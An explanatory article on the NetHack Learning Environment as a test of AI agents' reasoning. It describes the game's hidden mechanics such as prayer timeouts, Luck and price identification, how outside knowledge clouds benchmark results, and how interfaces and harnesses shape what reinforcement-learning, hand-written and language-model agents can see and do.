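# The NetHack Learning Environment as a test of agent reasoning, and the problem of outside knowledge

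## NetHack, its learning environment and the kinds of agent tested on it

NetHack is a free single-player computer game in which a hero explores a dungeon, fights monsters and tries to carry off a magical amulet. The DevTeam, a group of programmers who collaborate online, first released it in 1987 and still develops it. The game is a roguelike, a turn-based dungeon game with randomly generated levels and permanent death, in the tradition of the 1980 game *Rogue*. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced the NLE, software for testing artificial intelligence that lets a program play NetHack step by step and receive observations and rewards. Researchers have since used it to study how well artificial agents explore, plan and cope with unfamiliar situations.

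The results are hard to interpret, because many of the rules that decide a game of NetHack never appear on the screen. A player can work out such a rule during play or know it from earlier reading. For example, Medusa sits on a staircase the hero has to use, and her gaze kills any hero who sees her. One player might tie a towel over the hero's eyes because an earlier hero died from her gaze, another because they remember the Greek myth, and a third because they read about Medusa on a players' wiki. All three make the same move and earn the same score, so anyone who treats the score as evidence of reasoning has to find out how the player knew the rule.

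### How the game works

Nothing happens in NetHack until the player presses a key. NetHackWiki's *rec.games.roguelike.nethack FAQ* calls patience the most important factor in winning, because quick reactions don't help and a player can think about a single move for an hour.

The usual display is plain text. The official Guidebook, in the copy distributed by Arch Linux, recommends a screen of at least 24 lines by 80 columns, and the map takes up 21 of those lines. The hero is an @ sign, letters stand for monsters, # marks a corridor, and < and > are the stairs up and down. The map shows only the parts of the current level that the hero has already seen. A line above it shows messages, and two lines below it show the hero's condition. Wellons, in *Play NetHack*, shows a typical moment in which a tourist on dungeon level 6, at turn 3,717, with 48 of 48 hit points and 1,329 pieces of gold, has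 just blinded a wild dog with a camera flash.

The program generates most levels at random when the hero first enters them. It also shuffles the appearance of unidentified objects, so a pink potion may heal the hero in one game and cause blindness in the next. Certain landmarks appear in every game, but their positions vary. The Oracle, a character who sells hints, is somewhere between levels five and nine. A number called the seed determines a game's random choices and therefore its dungeon. Two games with the same seed and character begin in the same place with the same surroundings.

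A player can save a game of NetHack, but the program deletes the saved file when play resumes, so a player whose hero dies has to start a new game in a new dungeon. An episode is one game, from the first turn to death, victory or a cut-off.

Before the first turn the player picks a character or lets the program choose one. Each character has one of thirteen roles, such as valkyrie, wizard, monk or tourist, as well as one of five races, three moral alignments and two genders. The choice greatly affects difficulty. Wellons advises beginners to start with a valkyrie or a barbarian, who survive mistakes that would kill a wizard. An agent's result as a valkyrie is therefore weak evidence of how it would do as a tourist.

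*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the route to winning the game. The hero starts on the top level and must descend more than fifty levels to Moloch's Sanctum, take the Amulet of Yendor from the high priest who guards it, and climb all the way back. Leaving the dungeon with the Amulet leads to the four Elemental Planes and then to the Astral Plane, where the hero must find the high altar of their own god and offer the Amulet there. The god grants immortality in return, and players call this way of winning ascension. A single careless move can lose the game even near the end. Küttler and colleagues put an expert's winning game at tens of thousands of turns and an average winning game at hundreds of thousands.

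Much of the difficulty comes from hidden mechanics, which are rules that affect the outcome but aren't stated or directly shown on the screen. Küttler and colleagues give the example of a can of grease, which a hero might carry to the water around Medusa's island. A player who has just picked up the can sees only its name. Grease keeps the scrolls in a bag dry when applied to the bag, and it stops a kraken, a sea monster, from seizing and drowning the hero when applied to armour. If the can is cursed, however, the grease ends up on the hero's hands, and the hero drops their weapon and rings.

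These rules stay the same from game to game, while the dungeon and the appearance of objects change. A player can therefore learn from a guide what every potion does, but still has to find out which one is pink in the current game by looking, testing and inferring.

### Spoilers and the human standard

Players call any explanation of the game's workings a spoiler, since it can spoil the pleasure of finding out. The newsgroup FAQ includes a request that people who post spoilers put about twenty blank lines in front of them or encipher them. Its term for people who look for answers in the program itself is "source divers". NetHack's code is public and mostly written in C, so anyone who reads C can look up exactly how a rule works. *The Teleport Contest* (2026), an invitation to rewrite the game in JavaScript, gives the length of NetHack 5.0, released in May 2026, as 442,901 lines, though NLE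 runs an older version. Despite the code's length, Ryan and colleagues call reading it "practically a rite of passage" among enthusiasts.

NetHackWiki's *Spoiler* mentions hundreds of spoiler documents in English, from tables of weapons to complete guides, and includes the wiki's own articles among them. According to NetHackWiki's *Cheating*, most of the community has no ethical objection to spoilers, and some players regard them as a missing manual. The same page lists copying a saved game to restore it after a death as definite cheating. It adds that applying what one has read remains "a significant matter of skill", which is as relevant to machines as it is to people.

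It is harder to establish how many human winners have read spoilers. Probably most have, since spoilers circulate freely and players openly recommend them. In the NetHackWiki forum thread *Playing for 15 years . . . still no ascension*, one player who had started on the game's predecessor in 1986 reports a first ascension almost thirty years later and credits a less reckless style and the wiki. That is an anecdote, and a survey of a related game is a reason for caution. When the developers of Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup (DCSS) questioned their players in 2012, about 15% described themselves as thoroughly spoiled by the time of their first win, and 36% as completely or mostly unspoiled, at least about the monsters. These figures do not carry over to NetHack, however, because the games differ.

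A player can win NetHack without outside help. NetHackWiki points to a well-documented case and credits the Guidebook, the Oracle's hints and a great deal of persistence. Players have disagreed about how much such persistence can achieve. In a 2005 newsgroup discussion, *possibility of winning unspoiled (spoily)*, one participant argued that nobody could easily work out the ritual that opens the way to the Sanctum without having played *Zork*, an older text adventure, and admitted to having failed to find the way into an important tower even after reading spoilers. The other side replied that an unspoiled player who kept coming across strange buildings would eventually want to look inside. Both positions assume a player who remembers many earlier games, since permanent death erases the character but not the player's memory.

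Out-of-band knowledge is information about the game that the agent did not get by playing it. It includes what spoilers contain, and can come from wiki text, source code or recordings of other people's games. A test is open book if the agent may consult such material while it plays and closed book if it may not. The usual standard for human NetHack players is open book. Under a closed-book rule, people and language models can't consult the wiki but can still use what they remember of it.

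### The learning environment

Küttler and colleagues built NLE for research on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. They kept the rules of NetHack 3.6.6, released in March 2020, and added control over the seeds and a connection to Gym, then the standard interface between learning programs and simulated worlds. An earlier Gym version of NetHack, by Campbell and Verbrugge, had removed locked doors, traps, boulders and the need to identify objects. Küttler and colleagues thought these changes brought the game much closer to its simpler ancestor *Rogue*.

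The exchange between agent and game runs in steps. The agent sends one action, which corresponds to a key or key combination: move north, kick, eat, pray. The main text of the paper counts 93 actions and its appendix 98, sixteen of them for movement, and the match with what a person can do at the keyboard is close but has gaps. NLE passes the action to the game and returns a new observation, a reward and a signal that tells the agent whether the episode has ended. The observation consists of arrays of numbers:

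- the map, as a grid of 21 by 79 squares, each with a code for one of 5,991 possible symbols, and again as text characters with their colours
- 25 figures on the hero's position and condition, such as hit points, hunger and depth
- the current message, up to 256 characters long
- the inventory, with a written description of each object

Each step is one keypress, and a single turn can take several. Eating an apple takes one keypress for the command and another to choose the apple, and game time passes only after the second. An agent can press keys forever without a turn passing, so NLE's tasks subtract 0.001 from the reward for every action that does not advance the game's clock.

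Since winning was far beyond the agents of 2020, the environment came with seven smaller tasks.

| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Staircase | 100 for reaching the stairs down |
| Pet | 100 for reaching the stairs with the hero's pet alongside |
| Eat | the gain in nutrition |
| Gold | the amount of gold collected |
| Scout | 1 for each map square seen for the first time |
| Score | the increase in the game's own score |
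| Oracle | 1,000 for reaching the Oracle |

Küttler and colleagues would consider NLE solved once trained agents ascend in ten consecutive episodes, without retries, on seeds they have never seen and with randomly assigned characters. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future. As of October 2020, the longest human streak on the public server nethack.alt.org was 61 ascensions, though players there may have chosen their characters.

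Speed is one of two properties that made the game attractive for long-term research, and existing environments rarely offered both. On a laptop, with random actions, NLE ran at about 14,400 steps per second, compared with 900 for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and about 60 for an environment based on *Minecraft*. A billion steps would therefore take about 19 hours in NetHack and more than six months in *Minecraft*. By the time the paper was written, according to its acknowledgements, 863,918,816 simulated heroes had died in the project's games, far more games than a human could play.

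The other property is variety. Go-Explore, the best method for *Montezuma's Revenge* at the time, memorised sequences of actions that led back to promising places and explored from there, which worked because the game always responds in the same way. In NetHack those places do not exist in the next episode. Küttler and colleagues checked how much this matters by training agents on limited sets of seeds and testing them on 100 others. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those but poorly on new ones. The gap was small once training covered at least 1,000 seeds, which suggests that memorising dungeons was no longer feasible.

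New seeds produce new dungeons, so an agent gains nothing from remembering a floor plan, but it can still use remembered rules about things like grease or krakens, which apply in every dungeon.

Küttler and colleagues were open to agents using outside knowledge. They noted that human players often depend on it, and they listed the wiki, the spoilers and a public archive of more than five million human games as material that future agents might learn from. They also pointed out that the written advice is general and cannot serve as a step-by-step solution, because every dungeon is different. Facebook AI's announcement for a wider public, *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020), went further and said that progress would require agents to move beyond *tabula rasa* (blank slate) learning, for instance by drawing on the wiki. The evaluation rules are consistent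 with this view, since they forbid restoring saved games and manipulating the random numbers during a test but place no restriction on training.

This was a reasonable choice in 2020, because getting a learning agent to use a wiki page was itself an unsolved research problem. Language models, however, learn from huge collections of text before they start playing, so it is now hard to distinguish what they already knew from what they worked out during the game.

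A companion toolkit, MiniHack, followed in 2021 and lets researchers assemble small custom levels and tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and terrain.

### Three kinds of agent

NLE's designers had trained agents in mind. In reinforcement learning, a neural network begins by acting more or less at random, and a training algorithm then adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The example agents of Küttler and colleagues receive the whole map and, separately, the 9-by-9 area around the hero, combine these with the hero's statistics, and pass the result through a component that carries a memory from step to step. Each trained for a billion steps, with a new seed in every episode. Some also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages exploration when ordinary rewards are rare. In imitation learning, the network uses no rewards. It learns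 to predict the next move in recorded games and then plays the moves it predicts. An agent trained by reward alone is given no text about NetHack, but people still make choices for it. For instance, the example agents could only move, search, kick and eat.

Written bots, which the research literature also calls symbolic agents, follow rules that a programmer coded by hand. Players have built them since the early days of the game, and well-known examples include TAEB, BotHack and Saiph. Most combine search and planning methods with a long list of instructions, such as to pray when the hero's hit points fall below a seventh of their maximum. That threshold is a hidden mechanic that the programmer, not the bot, learned, usually from a spoiler or the source code. Written bots therefore encode out-of-band knowledge, and their results are useful as a rough measure of how far known rules can take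 a hero when applied consistently.

Agents driven by a language model are the most recent kind. Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, introduced an early one, NetPlay, and described it as the first zero-shot agent for the game with a language model at its core. Zero-shot means that the model received no training on the task itself, though its general training text can include any amount of writing about NetHack. A language model plays through a harness, the software that formats observations as text, offers tools, keeps a memory and sends the chosen moves to the game. Some harnesses only turn the map into words, while others can also find paths, manage notes and open reference works. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that a language-model agent won the game in September 2026 with access to the source code. To compare such models under common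 conditions, researchers often use *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark made up of the game environments NetHack, MiniHack, BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld and Baba Is AI.

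## Rules the game does not show

A good move is evidence of reasoning only if the player could have worked out the rule behind it during play. Some hidden rules have effects so obvious that a player can learn them from a single accident, while others have effects so faint or delayed that a player would need hundreds of games or a spoiler. The table sorts these rules by how a player could learn them without outside help.

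| Hidden mechanic | Example | What changes between games | How a player could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled appearances | which potion is the pink one | the answer itself | shop prices and cautious tests |
| Fixed rules with a visible result | a cockatrice corpse turns the hero to stone | nothing | one accident, if the player sees what caused it |
| Hidden counters | the time until the next safe prayer | the current value, but not the rule | indirect messages and comparisons between games |
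| Long required sequences | the ritual that opens the last level | places, but not steps | scattered hints and many failed attempts |

### Shuffled appearances

NetHack shuffles the descriptions of potions, scrolls, wands and rings in every game, so a player can't look up what a pink potion does in a spoiler. The player can drink it and see what happens, but checking its price in a shop is safer, because the price depends on what the object is, not what it looks like.

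Every kind of object has a base price in the source code. Bond, a player who wrote a guide to shop prices, notes that shops rarely charge exactly that. One set of adjustments turns the base price into a list price, and another depends on whether the hero is buying or selling. The adjustments are almost entirely predictable, so a player who knows them can work backwards from a shopkeeper's offer to the base price. *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (Raymond and Stephenson, 2020), the official Guidebook for the version that NLE uses, mentions one of these adjustments when it says that the hero's charisma can affect the price.

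Suppose this calculation gives the pink potion a base price of 50. *Potions and their direct effects in NetHack 3.4* (Hugo and O'Donnell, 2004) lists four potions at that price: booze, fruit juice, see invisible and sickness. The list predates NetHack 3.6, but *The NetHack Object Identification Spoiler* (Damerell, 2018) reports that not much has changed. The player can therefore rule out every other potion, and because the four are equally common, each has a one-in-four chance of being the pink one.

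MetaCPAN's *NetHack::PriceID*, a program that does this arithmetic, uses about five price groups for each class of object. If a shopkeeper offers 100 for an unknown scroll, the program returns amnesia, create monster, earth and taming as the four candidates. According to Steelypips' *id faq*, the price narrows many objects to two or three possibilities. The method fails for gems because shopkeepers price unidentified gems and worthless glass in the same way (NetHackWiki, *Price identification*). Damerell thinks a patient player who also uses other techniques can identify nearly every object in the game without risk.

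An agent that identifies a potion by its price is reasoning from evidence in the current game, but it also needs the price table, which is the same in every game. A player without spoilers would have to compile that table over many games by noting prices and later finding out what each object was.

### Fixed rules with a visible result

A cockatrice is a small monster whose touch turns living things to stone. A hero who picks up its corpse with bare hands dies at once, but a hero wearing gloves can carry the corpse and use it as a weapon. The result is obvious, so a player can learn the rule from one death.

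In NetHack's source code for prayer and sacrifice, *pray.c* (Margulies, Stephenson and Linhart, 2019), the rule also applies to a hero who offers a cockatrice corpse on an altar, because the hero has to handle the corpse to offer it. A player who has understood that touching is the problem could generalise to this case without trying it.

Old corpses are harder to learn about. According to NetHackWiki's *Sickness*, eating a very old corpse can cause food poisoning, which kills the hero after a delay. The status line meanwhile shows *FoodPois*, so the player knows what is wrong and has some time to look for a cure. But the danger is hard to recognise beforehand, because a corpse looks the same after ten turns as after a hundred. The player has to remember when the monster died, and if the hero's pet killed it out of sight, the player may never have known.

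A corpse's age also matters when the player sacrifices it on an altar. Margulies and colleagues give a corpse no value if the monster died more than 50 turns ago, except for acid blobs. The player sees only that nothing happens. In the Guidebook, Raymond and Stephenson recommend sacrificing recently killed monsters but don't say how recently they must have died.

### Hidden counters: prayer

Prayer can rescue a hero from almost certain death, but only if the hero has not prayed too recently. The game tracks this with a number called the prayer timeout, which the screen never shows. According to NetHackWiki's *Religion*, it starts at 300 and falls by one each turn until it reaches zero.

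How low the prayer timeout must be depends on how much trouble the hero is in. The limits in the source code are below, along with the first turn on which a hero who has not yet prayed can pray safely.

| The hero's condition | Highest safe timeout | First safe turn |
|---|---|---|
| Major trouble, such as food poisoning, weakness from hunger or very low hit points | 200 | 101 |
| Minor trouble, such as ordinary hunger or blindness | 100 | 201 |
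| No trouble | 0 | 301 |

Prayer also depends on three other hidden numbers. The hero's Luck must not be negative, their god must not already be angry, and their alignment record, a running tally of good and bad conduct, must not be below zero. Prayer also fails anywhere in Gehennom, the underworld that makes up the lower part of the dungeon.

The sample screen in the Guidebook shows a hero on turn 257 with 9 of 12 hit points and the word *Weak*, which means the hero badly needs food. If this hero has not prayed before, the prayer timeout is 44. Weakness from hunger is major trouble, for which the limit is 200, so a prayer will work if the other three numbers are acceptable. If the hero were not weak, there would be no trouble, the limit would be zero, and a prayer on that turn would come too soon.

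A hero is sometimes better off letting hunger get worse before praying. When the prayer timeout is 150, prayer is too early for a hero who is only hungry but safe for one who is weak.

A hero with five or fewer hit points is always in major trouble. Above five, the threshold for major trouble is a fraction of the hero's maximum hit points that depends on experience level: a fifth at levels 1 to 5, a sixth at levels 6 to 13, a seventh at levels 14 to 21, an eighth at levels 22 to 29 and a ninth at level 30. In this calculation, the code counts the maximum as no more than 15 times the hero's level.

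According to a comment in the code, the divisor used to be seven for everyone, so the one-seventh rule that many hand-written bots follow is out of date. At low levels the old rule does little harm beyond making a hero wait longer than necessary to pray, though the hero may die while waiting. At level 25 it can make a hero pray too early. A hero with 14 of 100 hit points qualifies under the old rule but not the current one, and the prayer will fail if the timeout is above zero.

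The player learns the outcome of a prayer from a series of short messages. After the player confirms, the hero begins to pray and is helpless for three turns. If the prayer is going to succeed, a shimmering light surrounds the hero, who is safe from almost all harm until the prayer ends. The next message gives the god's mood as satisfied, pleased or well-pleased, depending on the alignment record. If the problem was low hit points, the hero then feels "much better" and regains all of them.

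When a prayer comes too early, no light appears and monsters can go on attacking the helpless hero. Luck drops by three, the god's anger rises by one, and the code picks a punishment at random. The first early prayer is fairly mild for a hero whose Luck was zero and whose alignment record is at least 4. Half the time the player only reads that the god is displeased, and otherwise the hero loses a point of wisdom and an experience level. By the third early prayer in a row, the hero has a one-in-four chance of being hit by a lightning bolt followed by a disintegration beam. Every failure changes the odds for the next, so a player can't repeat the experiment under the same conditions within one game.

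After either outcome, the code sets the timeout to a new random value, typically several hundred turns. A player who knows the rules can calculate the timeout exactly before the first prayer of the game, but can only estimate it afterward.

A failed prayer is also hard to interpret, because the message that the god is displeased can result from a high timeout, bad Luck, earlier anger or a negative alignment record. A few messages are more specific. "Thou hast strayed from the path" indicates a negative alignment record, and a player who prays in Gehennom learns that the god can't help there.

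Sacrifices at an altar reveal more about the prayer timeout. If the hero's god isn't angry and the alignment record isn't negative, sacrificing a fresh corpse on an altar of the hero's own alignment lowers the timeout by an amount that depends on the monster's difficulty. For a hero who isn't chaotic, a typical monster of difficulty 3 lowers it by 50 turns. The game then displays one of two messages: "a hopeful feeling" means the timeout is still above zero, and "a feeling of reconciliation" means it has reached zero. A player who noticed the pattern could use it to find out when it is safe to pray, but neither message mentions prayer.

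### Hidden counters: Luck

Luck runs from −13 to 13 and affects many events, including whether the hero hits a monster, finds a secret door or gets a good result from prayer. NetHackWiki's *Luck* lists dozens of ways to change it. Breaking a mirror lowers Luck by two points, and throwing an identified valuable gem to a unicorn of the hero's own alignment raises it by five. Unless the hero carries a luckstone or a similar object, Luck normally moves one point towards zero on every turn divisible by 600.

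Suppose a hero with Luck of zero breaks a mirror on turn 1,000. Luck falls to −2, rises to −1 on turn 1,200 and returns to zero on turn 1,800. If the hero is close to death on turn 1,500 and prays with a timeout of zero, the prayer fails because Luck is still negative. The only message is that the god is displeased, and the player has to connect this with a mirror that broke 500 turns earlier. Knowing the superstition about mirrors would help, but that is also knowledge from outside the game.

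The date on which a game starts affects Luck. If a game starts on Friday the 13th, Luck tends towards −1 instead of zero, so prayers fail until something raises it. A message at the start warns of bad luck but doesn't mention prayer. On a full moon, Luck starts at +1. Most effects of Luck are small shifts in probability, so a player could play for years without noticing them.

### Long required sequences

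Some parts of the game require several steps, and missing one can make the others useless. The best-known example is the ritual that opens Moloch's Sanctum, the level where the high priest guards the Amulet. The hero has to win a bell, a candelabrum and a book from three different enemies and attach seven candles to the candelabrum. The hero must then find a particular square on the level above the Sanctum, light the candles, ring the bell and read the book there. The square vibrates when the hero steps on it, which helps the player identify it, but a player who arrives without the candles may have to go a long way back for them.

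The hero can also ruin the sequence long before reaching that level. The bell comes from a separate adventure called the Quest, and the Quest leader turns away anyone who has permanently changed alignment. According to NetHackWiki, a hero who converts to another god before the Quest can no longer win. The game continues as usual, perhaps for tens of thousands of turns, so the player may never find out what went wrong.

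The castle drawbridge is a fairer puzzle. It opens to a five-note tune that differs from game to game. Margulies and colleagues let a god reveal the tune as a reward for prayer. The god first hints that the castle requires the right tune, and on a later occasion gives the notes. A player can also work out the tune by playing guesses near the drawbridge, where the sounds of gears and tumblers show how many notes are right, as in the board game *Mastermind*. A player who has read a spoiler knows what the sounds mean but still has to deduce the tune.

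The last step of the game, offering the Amulet, can also go wrong. The Astral Plane has three high altars, one for each alignment, in a random arrangement. A hero who offers the Amulet at another god's altar survives but does not ascend. Offering it at Moloch's high altar in the Sanctum kills the hero.

Players who offer the Amulet too early may get a hint. A hero who has left Gehennom with the Amulet and offers it at an ordinary altar of their own god feels "an urge to return to the surface", which the programmers describe in a comment as a big hint. But offering it on the wrong high altar ends the game, so a player can learn from that mistake only by getting another hero that far.

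### Hints available within the game

Players who avoid spoilers still get some help from NetHack's Guidebook, which explains the commands and symbols and gives a little advice, such as engraving "Elbereth" on the floor to stop most monsters from attacking hand-to-hand. In its entry on prayer, Raymond and Stephenson warn against praying again too soon and add that "entering the dungeon alive is treated as having received help." A careful reader can conclude that there is a waiting period and that it is already running on the first turn. The entry does not state how long the period lasts or that serious trouble shortens it.

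The Guidebook comes with the game, but NLE's observations don't include it. A researcher who puts it in a language model's instructions therefore adds outside knowledge, although far less than the wiki contains. An agent without the Guidebook has less help than an ordinary human beginner.

Other hints turn up during play. The Oracle sells rumours cheaply and, for a higher price, longer passages about how something works. According to one of these passages, a cockatrice petrifies whatever it touches, and eating a dead lizard is a remedy. Rumours also come in fortune cookies, and some of them are false, so players need some judgement to use them. For example, NetBSD's *rumors*, a list from NetHack's forerunner Hack, includes "Death is just around the next door" as well as the sound advice "Dead lizards protect against a cockatrice."

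The most frequent hints are the messages at the top of the screen. Küttler and colleagues quote a sequence in which a powerful monster kills the hero, the hero's medallion grows warm and crumbles to dust, and the hero comes back to life. Anyone who can read English will conclude that the medallion prevented the death. The cause of death shown at the end of a game is also a useful hint. For a hero killed by divine punishment, it is given as the wrath of a particular god.

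### How many games it takes to learn one rule

Without such messages, a player has to learn from how often things go wrong. Suppose there are two ways of dealing with a certain danger, and that one kills the hero 50% of the time and the other 10%. The player doesn't know these figures and wants to find out whether the two differ. A standard approximation for the number of trials needed with each method is

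n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.5 − 0.1)² ≈ 16.7

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The rest of the formula compares the random variation in the outcomes with the size of the difference. The result rounds up to 17 trials of each method, or 34 in total. If the danger arises once in ten games, the player needs about 340 games to complete them.

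This is an illustration, not a measurement of how anyone learns NetHack. It assumes that the player already knows which two methods to compare, uses each equally often, remembers every result and can tell which deaths to count. It also assumes that the trials are independent and otherwise alike. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, and a slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 20 trials per method, or 400 games. A smaller difference takes far more games to detect. To tell a 50% risk from a 30% one, the player would need 91 trials of each method, or about 1,820 games.

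Causal clues can greatly shorten the search. If the game prints a message that names the dangerous method as the cause of death, one death may be enough to learn the rule. A player who always uses that method will die from it once in 20 games on average, since the danger arises in one game out of ten and kills half the time. The message also gives the player a reason to suspect that method in the first place, which the calculation leaves out.

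This advantage depends on being able to read. A language model or a person understands at once what tainted meat is, but a reinforcement-learning agent trained from scratch receives the message as a row of character codes. It has to learn from experience that certain codes tend to come before death, so it is closer to the player who can only count.

Rules without randomness take fewer games to learn. If a player's first prayer of a game is made in major trouble, and the other hidden numbers are at acceptable values, it fails through turn 100 and succeeds from turn 101. A player who could arrange such trouble at will could search the first 300 turns for this boundary by halving the range of possible turns with each new game, and would find it in at most nine games. The player would first have to suspect that the turn number matters, and the Guidebook's hint helps with that.

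Each of these estimates covers one rule, and NetHack has hundreds. A player can study many rules in the same games, but gets very few chances to test those that involve rare monsters or the last levels. This helps explain why people who have played for years still use spoilers.

### Random generation and memorisation

*BALROG* describes its games as hard to solve by simple memorisation, because the program generates each instance at random and an agent is unlikely to meet the same one twice. This is true of dungeons, as the training experiments of Küttler and colleagues suggest.

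Memory is still useful in a new dungeon because the rules stay the same. In every dungeon, a prayer on turn 101 can save a dying hero, a cockatrice corpse is deadly to bare hands, and the ritual at the bottom needs seven candles. A new seed never changes the rules, though the developers sometimes do in a new version, such as 5.0, which *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (Raymond and Stephenson, 2026) documents.

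The claim is defensible if "simple memorisation" means only replaying stored moves. An agent that remembers the rules must still recognise the situation, combine several rules and adapt them to the current dungeon, and doing this well shows a real ability. However, *BALROG* also lists deducing the environment's dynamics, or working out how the game behaves, among the skills that NetHack tests. The defence fails for that skill, because an agent that already knows the rules does not need to deduce them. *BALROG* reports that language models can answer questions about the game's mechanics.

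Random generation protects some of the four kinds of hidden mechanic from outside knowledge better than others. It works best for shuffled appearances and the castle tune, where the agent has to gather evidence in the current game even if it already knows the method. It does not protect fixed rules or the steps of the ritual. Hidden counters fall in between, since an agent can recall the limits for prayer but has to keep track of when the hero last prayed.

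Some moves point directly to recall. An agent that has never played before and has received no instructions about prayer, yet waits until just after turn 100 to pray, is unlikely to have learned this from the screen. The same is true of an agent at level 3 that consistently prays when its hit points fall to one-seventh of its maximum. The limit at that level is one-fifth in the version it is playing, and the one-seventh figure comes from older versions and the guides written for them.

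## What the interface and the harness do for the agent

The software between NetHack and the agent determines what the agent sees and which moves it can make, and sometimes makes part of the decision for it. An agent that knows exactly when to pray can't use that knowledge if it can't see its hit points or press the key for prayer. A NetHack score therefore depends on both the agent and this software.

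### One throw, step by step

Suppose a jackal is approaching from the east and the hero has a dagger. A person presses t for throw, and the game shows a prompt listing the letters of suitable items, say a, b and h. The person then presses b for the dagger and l for east. The hero throws the dagger, which takes one turn.

In NLE the same throw takes three steps. The agent receives an observation that shows the jackal as a code on the map, and sends the action for t. NLE passes the key to the game and returns a second observation. The map is unchanged, but the message now contains the game's question as a row of character codes. The agent has to pick out the item letters in the question, find them in a separate list of the hero's possessions and work out which is the dagger.

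NLE's actions are keys, and the same key can have more than one meaning. The b key moves the hero southwest in normal play but also selects item b, so the agent has to send "move southwest" to choose the dagger and then "move east" to aim it. To choose item a, it would send the command for applying a tool. Küttler and colleagues note that even the save command can be useful, because its key, S, may be the letter of an object. People hardly notice these double meanings, but a network that learns by trial and error has to discover them.

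A small action set can rule out some choices. The 2020 example agents could move, search, kick and eat, and those commands use only ten lower-case letters (b, e, h, j, k, l, n, s, u and y). An agent that started to eat therefore could not press d to select a food ration. NLE also defines a list of 76 useful actions, which leaves out commands that rarely help, such as printing the version number. The NetHack Challenge task has the largest set, with 121 actions according to *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023).

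When a report is too long for the message line, the game waits for a keypress before showing the rest. By default, NLE presses that key for the agent. This saves steps, but the agent can miss the earlier part of the report, which may contain a clue to a hidden mechanic.

### What the agent sees and what a person sees

The first ten arrays below are NLE's default observation. The last three reproduce the complete text screen.

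| Array | Contents | What a person at a text screen has |
|---|---|---|
| *glyphs* | a code for the thing shown on each map square | a character, and a command to ask what it stands for |
| *chars*, *colors*, *specials* | the character, colour and highlighting of each square | the same |
| *blstats* | 25 figures, including the hero's coordinates, hunger and the turn number | most of the figures, but not the coordinates |
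| *message* | the current message | the same |
| *inv_glyphs*, *inv_strs*, *inv_letters*, *inv_oclasses* | code, description, letter and class of up to 55 objects | a list that opens with the i key |
| *tty_chars*, *tty_colors*, *tty_cursor* | the whole screen, including open menus | the same |

*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) describes the full observation as far richer than a human player's view. For example, a wolf and a jackal both appear on screen as the letter d but have different codes in *glyphs*. A person can get the same information by pointing at the letter and asking the game to describe it. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), which introduced the toolkit for custom levels, adds these descriptions to the observation as text, along with views centred on the hero.

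Most of the extra data therefore saves keypresses without revealing hidden information. The 25 figures don't include the prayer timeout or Luck, so those counters are as hidden from a program as from a person. But keeping them hidden depends on the researcher, because the software beneath the standard interface gives access to much of the game's internal state. Passing some of that state to the agent would change what is being tested.

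In other respects agents often see less than people do. The 25 figures leave out the hero's role, race and alignment, which a person knows from the first turn. The game has commands that display the hero's attributes, the objects identified so far and an overview of the dungeon, but they display these as on-screen text, which many trained agents don't receive in a usable form.

According to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), the competing program RAPH read details of spells and of items on the floor from the screen because NLE did not supply them directly. It also split each decision into the type of action, the direction and the item, so that choosing a dagger and walking southwest were no longer represented by the same action.

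### A study that repaired the interface

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a 2026 article in the blog-post track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that interfaces like these make much of the game inaccessible to agents. It proposes five changes for agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Three of the changes each come with a small MiniHack task that an agent can solve only if the change works.

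| Change | How it works | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Words instead of characters | a vocabulary of the 3,000 commonest words in the messages of recorded human games | none of its own |
| Visible menus | software finds an open menu on the screen, passes on its lines and offers actions such as "menu option 1" | pick up the gem named "pick me up" from a pile of two in random order |
| Item prompts | software matches the letters in a prompt with the objects they stand for | drop only the gem named "put me down" |
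| Permanent inventory | the agent receives the description of every object at every step | fight fire-based or ice-based enemies, depending on which protective ring the hero wears |
| Role, race and alignment | software opens the attributes screen at the start and stores the answer | none of its own |

With the changes, agents learned to solve all three tasks. In the gem tasks, the agent had lacked only a way to see the label and select it. The agent learns its vocabulary from scratch, so the name "pick me up" is no more of an instruction to it than any other label, and it learns through rewards which label to choose.

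The ring task requires slightly more, because the agent has to connect an item it is wearing with the enemy it should fight. An agent that can't see the ring has no basis for that choice, so a poor result would reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning.

On the full game, all the changes together produced what the article calls a modest improvement in the scout score, which counts map squares seen for the first time, for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The article reports only the combined effect on the full game, so it's unclear which change helped there. The small gain suggests that the interface was one of several obstacles. An agent that can read a menu of spells still has to learn what each spell does and survive long enough to use it.

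These changes add very little knowledge of the game. The word list comes from human games, so the agent can learn from it which words are common, but not what they mean. Matching a letter with an object applies a keyboard convention, and the agent still decides which object to throw.

### The parts of a language-model harness

Language models need more translation because they take in text, while NLE produces arrays of numbers. A harness can show the map as a grid of characters, describe it in sentences, or do both. *BALROG* uses software that does both.

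A character map preserves every position, but a language model receives it as one long string. If each row has 79 characters and a line break, the square south of the hero comes 80 characters later, and the square to the southeast comes 81 later. The model has to recover the columns from that string. A harness that instead writes a sentence such as "a door lies to the east" has already done some of this spatial reasoning for the model, but the sentence may leave out a wall between the hero and the door.

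The length of the history matters just as much. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a study of memory in language-model agents, notes that *BALROG*'s official agent gets the last 16 observations and no tools. An agent that prayed 300 steps ago may know all the rules about the prayer timeout, but it can no longer see any evidence that it prayed.

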